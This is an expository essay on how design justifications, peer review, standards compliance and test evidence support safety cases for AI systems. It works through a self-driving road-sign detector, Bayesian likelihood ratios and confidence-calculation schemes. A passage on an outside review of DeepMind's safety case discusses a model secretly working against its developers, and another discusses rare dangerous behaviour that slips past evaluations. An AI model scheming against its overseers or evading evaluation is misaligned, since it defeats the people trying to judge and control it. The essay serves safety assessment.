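# Design justifications, peer review and standards compliance as evidence that an AI system is safe

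## What it means to show that a design choice was sound

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that gives people grounds to believe that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Builders of nuclear plants, aircraft and railways have practised it for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to borrow its methods. A developer who wants a regulator, a hospital or a board of directors to accept an AI system usually presents test results, a written record of why the team made its design choices, the approval of reviewers, and evidence of compliance with recognised standards. The last three concern the people and the procedure behind the system. It is less clear whether they also show that the system is safe, and a single small design choice can illustrate the difficulty.

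*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined team choosing what type of model to train to find road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. The team picks YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because other developers have already used it successfully in autonomous driving. The team records the choice in its development log, which tracks design decisions and the reasons for them, and notes the model's known benefits and problems. To save computing time, it then starts training from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that trucks and cars operate in similar scenes.

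These are decent reasons, and engineers often rely on them because a team that tried every possible architecture from scratch would never finish. But success in a similar context supports a design choice only as far as the contexts are similar. In the same worked example, the images come from Germany, while the car will drive on British roads with a different camera. The team answers that it removes the signs that do not occur in Britain and that the two cameras have comparable characteristics. Whoever approves the car needs a way to judge whether such answers are good enough.

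### From a hazard to a claim

Safety engineers start by identifying hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes both definitions from an international guide. For the sign detector, the obvious hazard is missing a stop sign, because the car may then enter a junction at speed. Detecting a sign that isn't there is also a hazard, because the car may brake unexpectedly and be hit from behind.

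A safety requirement is a condition the system must meet to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. To derive requirements for a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues start with the number of missed signs per thousand miles that people could accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They combine this with the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. Because the car sees each sign in many video frames and needs room to brake in bad weather, they then convert that chance into a requirement based on frames and distance. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

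Such numbers make sense only for a particular car. At 30 frames a second, a detector just inside the 1 percent limit could report a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the rest of the car ignores isolated detections.

A safety case pulls this material together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting; the British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. A claim is a statement in the safety case that can be true or false and needs support. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as test results or records, and the argument explains why that material is enough. One branch of the case for the sign detector, simplified from Paterson and colleagues, looks like this:

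- Claim: the team developed the detector adequately.
  - Claim: the detector meets its safety requirements on the team's own test images. Evidence: the test results.
  - Claim: the team's approach to building the detector was appropriate.
    - Claim: YOLO is an appropriate type of model. Evidence: the development log.
    - Claim: the model's parameters are appropriate. Evidence: the development log.
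    - Claim: the development process was appropriate. Evidence: the development log.

The tree follows AMLAS, a method the same researchers developed at the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. Three separate claims in the tree rest on one document, a log written by the people who made the design choices. This is hard to avoid because only they know their reasons, but an assessor who accepts the log without checking it has accepted all three claims.

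A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. "Nobody has tried YOLO with this camera" would be one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, contains a real example. DeepMind's case included the premise that a model secretly working against its developers would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software deployment sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, even though nobody had hidden anything. This doesn't prove that Gemini was dangerous, but DeepMind would have to repair the premise or support it better.

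### Four claims that people run together

A developer who calls YOLO "a sound choice" might mean any of these:

- The choice was reasoned: the team had grounds for it and weighed alternatives.
- The choice followed accepted practice.
- The finished system meets its specification.
- The system is safe in use.

It is easy to assume that the first item on this list leads to the last, but each step between them can fail. Suppose the engineers who train the detector also pick the images for its final test, and write in the log that nobody knows the camera better. That is a real reason, but the choice goes against accepted practice. Paterson and colleagues say it is crucial to keep verification data independent of model development, because otherwise information leaks from the test into the training and the score comes out too high.

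Suppose the team does this properly, with separate test images, trained labellers and spot checks on their work. The specification requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in rain, fog and glare as well as on clear days. This standard score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it places them. In an illustrative plot by Paterson and colleagues, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog passes a certain density. If the car will meet thicker fog than that, the detector fails its specification, even if the team followed a good procedure.

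A detector can also meet its specification and be dangerous. Suppose the team reads "95 percent of frames" as an average over the whole test set, which contains 1,000 stop signs with 170 frames of each (about what a camera records over 80 metres at 50 kilometres an hour). A detector that finds 950 signs in every frame and the other 50 in none scores exactly 95 percent, and a car that relies on it runs those 50 signs. Another detector that misses eight or nine scattered frames of every sign gets the same score, but may never cause the car to miss a sign.

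Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells an older case about a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after it had opened a valve to add catalyst. The process engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to mean the valve setting. The valve therefore stayed open, as specified, and the reactor overheated. For Shaw, the weak point is whether the specification accurately states what people need, and checking the code more carefully cannot fix a specification that doesn't.

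The same distinction applies in aviation, between correct software and a safe system. Rushby (2015) writes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the top claim of an assurance case for software is usually that the code meets its requirements, while a case for a whole system has to establish that the system is safe. When Rushby wrote, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but they had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that ran on software.

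A system can also be safe without good reasons behind its design. A detector chosen by coin toss may turn out to be safe, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide beforehand.

### Process evidence and direct evidence

Direct evidence comes from the system's behaviour or properties, such as test results, proofs and operating records. Process evidence concerns how people made and checked the system, and it includes design justifications, peer review and standards compliance. A design justification is a written account of the reasons for a design choice, the alternatives the team rejected and the assumptions it made. In peer review, qualified people who produced neither the design nor its safety argument examine both. Compliance means meeting the requirements of a named standard. A developer may declare its own compliance, or a third party may check it and put the result in writing, which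 is called certification.

A design justification is mainly evidence of whether the choice was reasoned, and a certificate is mainly evidence of whether the team followed accepted practice. What a review shows depends on what the reviewers had access to. Someone who reads only the log can vouch for the reasoning, while someone who reruns the tests also produces direct evidence. To conclude from a justification, certificate or review that a system is safe in use, an assessor must also assume that teams which reason, comply or submit to review in this way build safer systems than teams which don't. That assumption is empirical and may be false in a given field. Direct evidence also depends on an assumption, that the test conditions resembled those on the road, but the team can often check this by looking at the test images.

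Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes. It has to conclude that the system is safe enough, not only that the design adheres to standards or that the developer tested with the best available techniques. Under this rule, process evidence can support the argument but cannot complete it. Much established assurance works differently. The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft set 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby observes that they give no explicit rationale for why meeting them is sufficient.

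How much a piece of process evidence should change an assessor's confidence in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A log that a careless team could have written just as easily has a ratio close to one, so it should change the assessor's confidence very little.

### Why testing cannot settle it

An assessor can check for common failures by testing the car directly instead of reviewing its design documents, but rare failures would take an impractical amount of testing to measure.

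A driver-assistance practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in a hundred million hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). The team wants a test that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5 percent of the time, so it needs e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁸, that is 300 million hours without a failure. One car driving continuously would need about 34,000 years, and a fleet of a thousand cars would need about 34 years. The team could not change the software during the test.

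The most capable general-purpose models would need an even longer record of safe operation. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the acceptable probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10⁻⁷ a year, which by the same formula requires 30 million years of operation without such an event. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, worries about problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. For example, a hypothetical model that does something dangerous in one conversation in a million would have about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 100,000 conversations without incident. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same behaviour would occur about a hundred times a day.

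Mathematical proof can supply some of the missing direct evidence, but Paterson and colleagues note that current techniques do not scale to many of the networks used in industry. So assessors look at how developers built the system. They need this process evidence because direct evidence is scarce, but that scarcity does not make it strong. In aviation, its strength comes from the safety record of airliners developed under the guidelines. Rushby thinks well of that record but says its relevance becomes unclear when the methods or the kinds of system change.

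### What changes when a component has learned its behaviour

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers break requirements into increasingly detailed specifications, write code to match, and check each piece against its specification as they assemble the system. They draw this process as a V. A reviewer can find and read the lines of code that handle stop signs, for example, but a trained network has no such lines. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman for the view that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous.

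Data sets replace detailed specifications, so much of the design consists of choices about data. The team in Paterson and colleagues' example finds that it has too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. That decision may well affect the car's behavior in a storm more than the choice of YOLO does. Chance also plays a part, because the team trains many candidate models, all different, and selects among those that pass. The logged reasons for choosing YOLO apply equally to the candidates the team rejected.

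Engineers have been slow to treat data with as much suspicion as code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company's initial analysis was that it had validated its code in February and had released only data that night. The developer of a learned component can't make that excuse, because the component's behaviour comes from the data.

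Updates can make even a careful justification out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what large models can do only after training them, and that a supplier may change its language model without telling the companies that build on it. Buhl and colleagues deal with updates in their sketch by allowing one margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tooling, and another for further training. Once a developer exceeds the margins, it has to prepare a new safety case.

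### The 2026 dispute over frontier AI

Two 2024 papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and *Safety Cases* by Clymer and colleagues, shaped the idea of safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Both pointed to the use of safety cases in other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety at York, object that frontier developers have adopted the name but not most of the method. In established practice, a safety case develops with the system from the start of development to decommissioning, whereas the frontier versions mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that an absence of crashes in testing would never be enough. A case written afterwards can become "paper safety", a rubber stamp. If frontier developers don't use the older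 industries' methods, those industries' record is no longer a reason to trust the new safety cases.

The criticism is fair to most of this work but somewhat harsh on parts of it. Buhl and colleagues mention safety cases that developers begin before building a system and update throughout its life. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe a case that evolves during development, though they also say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. There was also a reason for the focus on release. AISI reasoned early on that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. If a model cannot cause the harm, how it was trained matters much less. This reasoning holds only while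 models lack those capabilities, and only if the tests would detect them.

Lee and colleagues make the better counter-argument, which is that classical safety cases assume precise specifications and hazards that engineers can identify systematically, and large models have neither. This is a good reason not to copy aviation's methods unchanged, but hardly a reason to delay, since a developer who can't predict what a model will be able to do has more reason to keep a running list of hazards from the first day of training. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at York, proposes an alternative that argues from the whole system. The evidence so far supports the critics' view of what developers publish. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case found no hazard identification, risk targets or classification of criticality published with it, though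 DeepMind may have such documents internally.

Neither camp has much outcome data. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though practitioners mostly believe they do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has doubts about safety cases in general and says in the same survey as Clymer that writing one puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so this complaint, like their own, applies to badly done cases.

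Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its creators understood the system, but that pressure to release quickly and the use of AI to generate documents have weakened that inference. They propose that decision-makers show their understanding separately, by explaining the system, predicting its behaviour and challenging the argument for its safety. They have devised tests for this but not yet tried them on anyone. The same problem affects other documents, such as development logs. A coherent, well-argued log was once hard to produce without knowing the system, but a team can now generate one with AI within hours.

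## How to judge the weight of a piece of evidence

An assessor can judge a well-argued development log by asking how likely they would be to see it if the design were unsound. This is more useful than asking whether a sound design would come with such a log, since it nearly always would. The same test works for a certificate, a clean review or a set of test results.

### The calculation for one item

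Bayes' rule turns the test into arithmetic, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 percent means odds of 1 and 80 percent means odds of 4. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, the rule is:

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C)

The likelihood ratio is P(E given C) divided by P(E given not C). Odds convert back to a probability when divided by one plus the odds.

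The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose an assessor sees 200 designs, of which 100 are sound (safe in their stated use) and 100 are not. A justification document comes with 95 of the sound designs and 80 of the unsound ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so finding the document raises the assessor's belief that a design is sound from 50 percent to 54 percent. Reviewers give a clean report to 70 of the sound designs and 20 of the unsound ones. That ratio is 3.5, so a clean report raises the belief from 50 percent to 78 percent. Counting gives the same answer, since 70 of the 90 designs with clean reports are sound.

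The document is much weaker evidence than a clean report, even though more of the sound designs have it, because most of the unsound designs have it too. Its absence is more informative than its presence. Only 5 percent of sound designs lack the document, against 20 percent of unsound ones, so a missing document lowers belief that the design is sound from 50 percent to 20 percent. A regulator can therefore have good reason to require the document even though having it is only weak evidence that a design is sound.

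The starting probability also matters. If only one design in ten is sound, the same clean report raises the probability that the design is sound from 10 percent to 28 percent, so the design is still probably unsafe.

### Confirmation measures

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of building and judging assurance cases, which includes having assessors explicitly weigh each piece of evidence. A claim can be highly probable given the evidence even if the evidence adds little support. An assessor who was already 95 percent sure of a design will be about 96 percent sure after reading the justification document above. A rule that accepts claims above some probability threshold could therefore accept this one even though the document barely raised its probability.

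Confirmation measures address this by scoring how much the evidence supports the claim, as opposed to how believable the claim is overall. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss one that I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, and another by Kemeny and Oppenheim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, who tried Assurance 2.0 on a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks, add measures by Keynes and Eells. For the two invented cases, starting from even odds and using logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

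| Measure | Formula | Document | Clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log of P(C given E) ÷ P(C) | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Good | log of P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C) | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | difference between P(E given C) and P(E given not C), divided by their sum | 0.09 | 0.56 |

All four measures give zero for evidence that makes no difference and a negative number for evidence against the claim, but they don't always rank evidence in the same order. An item with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a belief of 1 percent to about 9 percent, and a belief of 50 percent to about 91 percent. Keynes's measure is higher for the first change because belief grew ninefold, while Eells's is higher for the second because belief rose by 41 points. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is the same for both. This is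 useful in practice because two assessors who disagree about how far to trust a developer can still agree about the weight of a review.

Bloomfield and Rushby also think it is often easier to estimate how likely an observation is, given some state of the world, than how likely that state is, given the observation. In most cases they advise against putting numbers into these formulas. They think judging each probability as low, medium or high is enough to make an assessor consider the counterclaim, which they see as the main benefit.

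### From "a review took place" to "the design is safe"

The same piece of evidence can have a high likelihood ratio for one claim and a ratio of 1 for another. Suppose signed minutes exist for 98 percent of the reviews that took place and for 2 percent of those that didn't, because people sometimes sign minutes for a cancelled meeting. The minutes then have a ratio of 49 for the claim that a review took place. But if the developer reviews every design, safe and unsafe designs are equally likely to have minutes, so the minutes have a ratio of 1 for the claim that the design is safe, and only the reviewers' findings can help distinguish safe designs from unsafe ones.

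*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) splits the use of evidence into two steps. The first supports a claim about something measured, for instance that tests exercised a specified proportion of the code. The second uses that claim to support a useful one, such as that the software contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but might after a fault. The second step needs its own justification and often a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the step to work. Here the side-claim might be that the team measured that proportion on the code the machine executes, not on the source code. Confidence in the useful claim is the probability of that claim given the measured one, multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. If an assessor puts these at 90 and 80 percent, the result is 72 percent, even with perfect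 test records.

The cyberattack argument in Barrett and colleagues has a wider gap between its measured claim and its useful claim. The measured claim is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection. The useful claim is that no novel attack carried out with AI will do so. Historical records could settle the first claim, but the second also depends on whether future attacks will resemble past ones, which the records cannot settle.

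### What to ask about an item

Irrelevant evidence has a ratio of 1 however carefully someone collected it, so it makes sense to judge relevance first. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains why even test results can lack relevance. A measured failure rate usually counts every test input equally, but some inputs are far more common than others in operation, and nobody knows the true distribution for something as complex as driving. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1 percent of daytime images and 5 percent of night images. If 2 percent of the test images show night scenes, the measured failure rate is about 0.2 percent. In a car that does 30 percent of its driving at night, the rate is nearly 1.6 percent, about eight times as high.

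Approval is stronger evidence when the reviewers are independent of the developer. People who chose a design tend to overlook its faults, so they are fairly likely to approve it even when it is bad. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the safety case. But reviewers also need to be competent. Graydon and Holloway (2016) illustrate this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* with two imaginary safety engineers who are hopelessly incompetent. One lists the hazards and the other verifies the list. A manager has documented their independence, and both have attended training. A published scoring scheme covers these points and whether information about the engineers' competence exists. That information exists because their failures are well known, so the scheme can rate the hazard list as highly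 trustworthy.

Even good reviewers can find only the flaws that show up in the material they are given. In the invented example, reviewers passed 20 percent of unsound designs. Suppose each unsound design has one serious flaw, and in half of them the flaw shows up only in the training data. Reviewers who receive the documents but not the data will pass all of that half and a fifth of the rest, or 60 percent of unsound designs. If they still pass 70 percent of sound designs, the ratio of the two pass rates falls from 3.5 to about 1.17, and their clean report is roughly as informative as the justification document.

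Evidence also loses weight when the system or its requirements change. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper gives the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether a test result is correct. A team validated its oracle thoroughly on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then, and the old validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed ones. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence zero weight. That is a bit harsh, because a team that built a good oracle once is more likely to have updated it properly, but it is the right starting point when a developer presents last year's tests of a model that has since been retrained.

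Finally, an assessor should ask how easily the developer could have obtained the same evidence for an unsound design. If AI writing tools let the teams behind unsound designs produce a justification document 95 percent of the time instead of 80, the document's ratio drops to 1. Selection has a similar effect. Suppose a developer commissions five separate reviews and shows the assessor one clean report. If each review passes unsound designs 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, an unsound design has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one clean report. A sound design is almost certain to get one. The ratio is therefore about 1.5 instead of 3.5, and belief rises only to 60 percent. The assessor can't tell from the report how many reviews there were, so has to ask.

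### The case against putting numbers on confidence

Nobody has good data to replace the invented figures for the weight of evidence. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, point out that some industries have baseline figures for the reliability of components, but that figures for how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim are generally unavailable. Assessors therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and expressing it with decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement.

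Graydon and Holloway's study was mainly about calculating confidence in a whole safety argument, which is more ambitious than weighing a single piece of evidence. They examined twelve published schemes for doing this and found that nine gave implausible answers in some cases. They could not test the other three in this way, because two had no worked example that they could reproduce and the third had an example that was unsuitable for building counterexamples.

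One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard turns from good to very bad, the calculated support for the claim that the team has dealt with all the hazards falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the others outweighs it. If the analysts then describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, support falls to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence haven't changed.

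Another scheme uses several inputs, including confidence that the list of hazards is complete, to calculate confidence that a system is safe. When confidence in the list drops from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, the calculated confidence in safety drops only from about 90 percent to 86 percent. Someone with so little confidence in the list would not be 86 percent confident that the system is safe.

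Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in favour of the schemes: one experiment with 31 master's students, and one survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a scheme would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted to know whether different people applying a scheme to the same argument would get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores had fewer accidents.

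Practitioners also doubt quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of these methods and one had a positive view. In their own trial, Barrett and colleagues try to make the estimates less subjective by having language models act as a panel of experts. They describe the method as reproducible, which meets one of the objections. But a method can be reproducible without being useful. Graydon and Holloway remark that a scheme that always answered "medium" would also be repeatable.

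### The defenders' reply

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of these counterexamples and argue that the problem is the order of work. Most of the schemes use one calculation to decide both whether an argument holds together and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that every claim follows from the claims beneath it, and they look for defeaters and resolve them. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes these checks. An argument with very bad evidence about one of its 21 hazards would fail before confidence was calculated.

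A hazard list that nobody trusts would fail in the same way. For less extreme cases, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiply confidence in it by confidence that the team has eliminated the listed hazards. If confidence in the elimination is 90 percent, then 99.9 percent confidence in the list gives 89.9 percent confidence in safety, and 85 percent gives 76.5 percent. These results are more sensible than those of the original scheme.

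The reply is weaker on how analysts divide up hazards. For some arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in the separate parts, so two parts at 95 and 50 percent give 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger part into ten, each still at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. They call this contrived, because confidence in each small part ought to be lower than confidence in the whole. That may be so, but the formula does not enforce it, and a developer who wants a high score has a reason not to lower the figures.

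The reply also depends heavily on the earlier check, in which people judge whether an argument is sound. If they judge badly, the later calculation starts from a flawed argument. The trials that Graydon and Holloway asked for are still missing. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations and a more modest role will persuade practitioners, but they have not shown that they will.

They have also stopped recommending two older formulas for general use, one that multiplies the confidence in all the parts of an argument and one that adds up the doubts, because both give very low confidence for any large argument, whatever its structure. Barrett and colleagues used those formulas when they found that 95 percent confidence in a small fragment of seven parts required 99.3 percent confidence in each part. Their result therefore reflects the formulas as much as AI safety cases. Combining items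 that depend on one another is a separate problem.

Avoiding numbers also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. As an example of the risks of using numbers, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

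Estimating probabilities as ranges is a reasonable compromise for a single piece of evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks reviewers pass between 60 and 80 percent of sound designs and between 10 and 40 percent of unsound ones. A pass is then between 1.5 and 8 times as likely for a sound design as for an unsound one, so it raises a 50 percent belief that the design is sound to between 60 and 89 percent. Most of that spread comes from the second range, so the assessor's next step should be to find out how often these reviewers miss serious faults, perhaps by giving them designs with known faults.

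### Subjective logic

A single probability cannot distinguish a judgement based on a lot of evidence from one based on almost none. Subjective logic, a calculus developed by Audun Jøsang, keeps the two apart by dividing an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply it to whole safety arguments. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against, the formulas are:

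- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight, and a larger number would make uncertainty shrink more slowly. The ordinary probability is the belief plus half the uncertainty, assuming even odds before any evidence. Two successes and no failures give a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, so the probability is 75 percent. With 150 successes and 50 failures the probability is also about 75 percent, but the uncertainty is only 0.01. An assessor would probably want more tests in the first case and a better system in the second.

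Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the formulas to a detector for traffic cones at road works. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives belief 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. They then add uncertainty by hand, because the formulas account for the number of observations but not the quality of the data set. This is the relevance problem again, and the size of the correction depends on judgement.

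The researchers also update the opinion while the car is in use. A monitor measures the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each frame and records a violation when the share is too high. Under the ordinary Bayesian formulas, one violation after 10,000 clean observations would lower the probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The researchers depart from Bayes' rule so that confidence grows slowly while there are no violations and drops at once after one. That makes sense for a warning system, but the result is closer to an alarm level than to a probability that the claim is true.

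In their paper on whole safety arguments, Herd and colleagues ask, for each step, how credible the conclusion is if the premise holds and how credible it is if the premise fails. The second question is similar to asking what an unsound design would look like. In their worked example, complete belief in every piece of evidence produces a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, because each step adds some uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, including one item with belief 0.6 and disbelief 0.3, the top claim has belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

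Bloomfield and Rushby complain that earlier methods of this kind try to judge soundness, objections and strength all at once, and their complaint applies to this example. The item with 0.3 disbelief adds to a top-level disbelief of only 0.05, partly because the argument includes another route to the same claim. Under Assurance 2.0, someone would have to find out what was wrong with that item before calculating anything. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas for combining evidence assume the items come from separate sources of information, which is often false when several metrics use the same data set or model. They also acknowledge that larger arguments need more of the paired opinions, most of which experts have to supply.

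## Writing down the reasons for a design choice

The easiest evidence for a developer to give an assessor is its own account of why it built the system the way it did. Many software teams already keep such accounts as architecture decision records, short files that each set out one decision with its context and consequences. A development log for a learned component is similar, but also has to cover choices about data and training.

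### What goes into an entry

Each entry in the log should contain:

- the choice, in enough detail that someone else could repeat it
- the hazard or safety requirement it affects
- the alternatives, with the reason for rejecting each one
- the assumptions that must hold for the choice to be a good one
- the evidence the team consulted
- a result that would make the team reverse the choice
- the author and the date

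The reversal result is easy to leave out, but it is probably the most useful item for an assessor. The team has to write it before running the test, because afterwards they can make almost any result look acceptable. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, compare this kind of record to preregistration, where scientists commit to a plan before collecting data. They give developers eight questions, including which examples show the desired behaviour, which features of those examples matter, and how the developers will compare competing models. The answers also help with debugging. If a detector works as its designers intended and still misses signs, the fault is in the design, but if it works some other way, they should look for a mistake in the implementation.

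### Stage 4 of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method behind the road-sign example, has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Engineers keep the development log during the fourth stage, model learning, which has three activities. They first train a candidate model, logging each choice of structure, learning strategy and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how large a step the training takes) with the reason for it. They then run the candidate on internal test data kept out of training, and return to training if it fails. Finally, they fill in a standard argument for the safety case.

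This argument claims that the model type, the parameters and the development process are each appropriate for meeting the safety requirements, and the log is the only evidence for these three claims. Faster training is therefore not a sufficient reason for a design choice. Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers also choose for cost, speed or ease of reuse, but the team then has to show that such choices don't compromise the safety requirements.

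The log records the choice of YOLO and the reuse of the truck network's weights (the numbers that a network learns in training). It also lists each training technique, such as blending pairs of images, with the improvement the engineers saw when they used it. If they combine techniques in a new way, they also have to show that the combination works, because techniques that have worked separately may not work together.

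The team then has to choose among the candidates that pass. Suppose candidate A misses 2 percent of the frames with stop signs and reports a phantom sign in 0.8 percent of the frames without one. Candidate B misses 4 percent and reports phantoms in 0.3 percent, and candidate C misses 4.5 percent and reports phantoms in 0.6 percent. All three are within the limits of 5 and 1 percent. The team can drop C, because B is better on both measures, but A misses fewer frames than B and B reports fewer phantoms than A. At 30 frames a second, A produces a phantom about every four seconds and B about every eleven. Which is safer depends on how the rest of the car handles a phantom or a missed frame, and the team has to work this out and record its reasoning.

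Stage 5 then tests the chosen model on images that the developers did not help collect, which may well reveal a poor choice of model type. The log matters most for problems that those images don't contain.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues think other types of machine learning may also benefit, and one group has applied the method to a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. But Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional components and not with generative models such as large language models. Developers of generative models can use the log, but they will often have no requirement comparable to "95 percent of frames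 within 80 metres" to justify their choices against.

### A sample entry, and how to question it

This entry combines the reasons in Paterson and colleagues' example with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Use YOLO as the sign detector. Start training from the weights of the network in our autonomous truck. |
| Requirement | The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. If it misses a sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. |
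| Alternatives | A two-stage detector found more small signs in our trial, but it processed 9 frames a second and the car needs 30. Training from random weights would take 12 days per candidate instead of 3. |
| Assumptions | (a) The car and the truck meet similar scenes. (b) The truck's weights are close enough to the ones we need that reusing them does not compromise the requirement. (c) Distant signs remain recognisable after we shrink each image to 640 pixels wide. |
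| Evidence | Published uses of YOLO in autonomous driving; the truck's test report; our speed trial of 3 March. Known problem: YOLO is weaker on small objects. |
| Reversal | We will stop using the truck's weights if detectors trained from random weights find at least 1 percentage point more of the stop-sign frames. We will reconsider YOLO if no candidate reaches 95 percent. |
| Author and date | J. Marsh, perception team, 6 March 2025, before the first full training run |

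The speed and training times are easy to check, because the trial should have left files behind and anyone can run it again. Checking assumption (c) takes only some arithmetic. If the camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 centimetres across covers about 16 pixels at 80 metres, and only about 5 after the team shrinks the image. The team has already noted that YOLO struggles with small objects, so this looks like a serious problem. Once somebody notices it, the solution may be as simple as cropping the image instead of shrinking it.

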